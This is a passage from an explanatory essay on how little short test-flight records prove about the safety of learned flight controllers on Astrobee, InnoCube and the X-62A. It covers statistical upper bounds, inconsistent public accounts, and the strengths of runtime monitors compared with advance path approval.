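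### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a controller fails with probability p on each flight, and the flights are independent. The chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. For 21 flights,

(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

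or about 13%. If one of eight attempts fails, the calculation has to include the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷ = 0.05

A robot that failed about 47% of the time would still have no more than one failure in about one of every 20 eight-trial sessions.

| Record | Highest failure rate consistent with it |
|---|---|
| No failures in 21 flights | 13% |
| InnoCube: all 15 December manoeuvres settled | 18% |
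| Astrobee: one failure in eight manoeuvres | 47% |
| Astrobee: one failure in two docking attempts | 97% |
| Astrobee: fallback worked the one time it was needed | 95% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. The last two are so high because one or two trials can rule out almost nothing. A team would need about 3,000 flights without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure in a thousand flights.

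The formula also assumes that all trials are alike, which is rarely true of test flights. Astrobee's eight manoeuvres included 20-degree turns in open space and docking, which is much harder. Combining their results makes docking look safer than it does on its own record. The eight manoeuvres also took place in one session, with the same robot and the same map, so a single fault could have spoiled several of them.

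InnoCube's 15 manoeuvres took place on just four days. If everything that could make a turn fail stayed the same throughout each day, the team would have only four independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 53%. The wheels did behave differently from turn to turn, so the evidence is equivalent to between four and fifteen independent trials.

The X-62A's 21 flights fit the formula even less well, because the software kept changing and a success by one version is only indirect evidence about the next. Kohler reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight.

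It is also unclear which flights the count of 21 covers. Defense One (2024) dates them from December 2022 through September 2023, the month of the dogfights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine describes 21 missions before the dogfights began. Accounts of the safety pilots also differ in scope. Kohler writes that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights, whereas Niles, in *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, reports 21 flights and says that the safety pilots never had to take over. Applying the 13% figure assumes that Niles's broader account is right.

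Even then, the figure would cover only pilot takeovers. None of these accounts gives the number of automatic safety trips, so a flight without a pilot takeover may still have had an automatic trip.

Teams can learn more from a few flights by recording how close each one came to its limits. Fifteen turns that all peaked below 12 degrees per second would be better evidence than fifteen that peaked at 19, although both sets count as fifteen successes. It also helps to keep the software unchanged for a series of flights and to count each type of manoeuvre separately.

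### Was the Astrobee flight flawless?

The US Naval Research Laboratory announced the Astrobee experiment in September 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, Winget (2025) writes that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt" within a five-minute window. Chapin and colleagues, who ran the experiment at the same laboratory, describe about seven minutes of testing and a failed docking. Winget does not mention the failure, and neither do Stewart and colleagues in their account of the flight, although they list redocking among the manoeuvres the policy completed.

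"First attempt" may mean the team's first session in space, which achieved its main aim. But "flawlessly" is the wrong word, because the onboard software had to take control from the policy during that session.

Whether the recovery counts as a success depends on what people are judging:

| Question | First docking attempt | Whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot complete the manoeuvre? | No | 7 of 8 |
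| Did the policy stay in control to the end? | No | 7 of 8 |
| Did the robot remain safe? | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Did the fallback work when needed? | Yes | 1 of 1 |

The monitor and the fallback worked during the recovery, which was arguably the most useful result of the day for anyone planning to supervise such a robot. The docking failed. It is unclear whether the policy also failed, because it could have responded sensibly to a wrong position estimate.

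A single success rate combining completed manoeuvres and interventions would be misleading. If safe recoveries counted as successes, a policy that needed rescuing on every flight would score 100%. If they counted as failures, a team could improve its score by loosening the limits so that the monitor intervened less often. Reporting completed manoeuvres and interventions separately avoids both problems.

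The public accounts of the X-62A are harder to assess because officials withheld many of the results. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports, citing a DARPA video, that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Shield AI describes "near-zero safety violations" as a top priority. That goal and the reported result may be consistent, but outsiders can't tell without a count of violations and a definition of what counts as one.

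### Monitoring compared with approval in advance

Suppose an astronaut has set up a delicate experiment in the middle of a module and nobody has added it to Astrobee's map. An operator previewing a planned path might notice that it runs straight through the experiment. A monitor would let the robot continue, because it can check only for hazards someone has already thought of, and no limit covers the experiment. With a forecast from rollouts, the operator can still spot some unlisted hazards, but has to consider everywhere the robot might go.

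Approving a flight path in advance doesn't protect against hardware faults that appear later. No review of a path would have revealed that InnoCube's X-axis wheel was about to stop responding, but a monitor that compared commands with wheel speeds could have caught it. Advance approval and monitoring work best together, but approval is weaker when a learned controller stores no path to review.

A monitor also does little to explain a controller's actions. When a measurement crosses a limit, the operator knows what happened but not why the controller chose the commands that led there. An engineer can check whether each term in the formula of InnoCube's hand-designed controller did what its designer intended. The engineer can replay recorded inputs through a network, but no separate design specifies what the command should have been.

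A clean record also doesn't show how the controller will perform in conditions the vehicle has not met. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well between their training examples and fail beyond them. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes experimental software that assesses how closely AI agents reproduce their simulated performance in flight. If flight performance begins to differ from simulation, a team has reason to distrust its simulations of conditions it hasn't flown. Close agreement would be encouraging, but only for conditions similar to those already flown.

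One could reply that people also judge ordinary controllers and human pilots mainly by their behaviour. For ordinary controllers, this is truer than it may sound. The InnoCube team manually tuned its hand-designed controller in simulation, but only the flights showed how well it and the learned policy coped with the real wheels. On two lists of commands, the hand-designed controller settled within one degree on 5 of 13 turns, and the policy did so on all 13.

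Chapin and colleagues write that spacecraft engineers often accept much lower performance in return for control software they can analyse mathematically, and that a large spacecraft may take tens of minutes or even hours to turn.

But a simple formula is more predictable. If it works for errors of 10 and 20 degrees, an engineer can calculate what it will do at 15, and also at 40. A network with 64 neurons in each layer might do something odd at 15 degrees, and a few successful flights can't rule that out. Both space teams recognise this. Chapin and colleagues say that future work must provide verifiable safety guarantees, and Djebko and colleagues call for formal verification to complement their monitor. In 2024, Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters that there was no route to certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning, according to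 Breaking Defense.

The comparison with pilots is weaker than it first looks, even though no examiner can read a pilot's brain. Examiners can watch a candidate handle a few emergencies and trust them with many others because pilots have a great deal in common. A pilot who has never practised a particular manoeuvre still knows that it must not break the wings, whereas nothing required the early simulated dogfighters to respect that limit. A pilot can also explain a route before take-off and answer questions about it afterwards, even if the answers are sometimes wrong.

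Some recent X-62A flights show how far a learned controller can depart from what pilots expect. In late 2025, AI agents flew the aircraft to evade simulated missiles, with a crew aboard who took over if an agent exceeded its safety parameters. Aerospace America reports that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away from the crew, which left them floating out of their seats. This works because pushing reverses the direction of the wings' lift, but a pilot who saw the aircraft bank right would have expected a right turn.

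A learned controller is in one respect easier to judge by its behaviour than a pilot. Engineers can run the same network through a million simulated dockings and replay the exact measurements from a failed one as often as they like, which no examiner can do with a person. But a team that retrains the network between flights has to repeat much of the testing.
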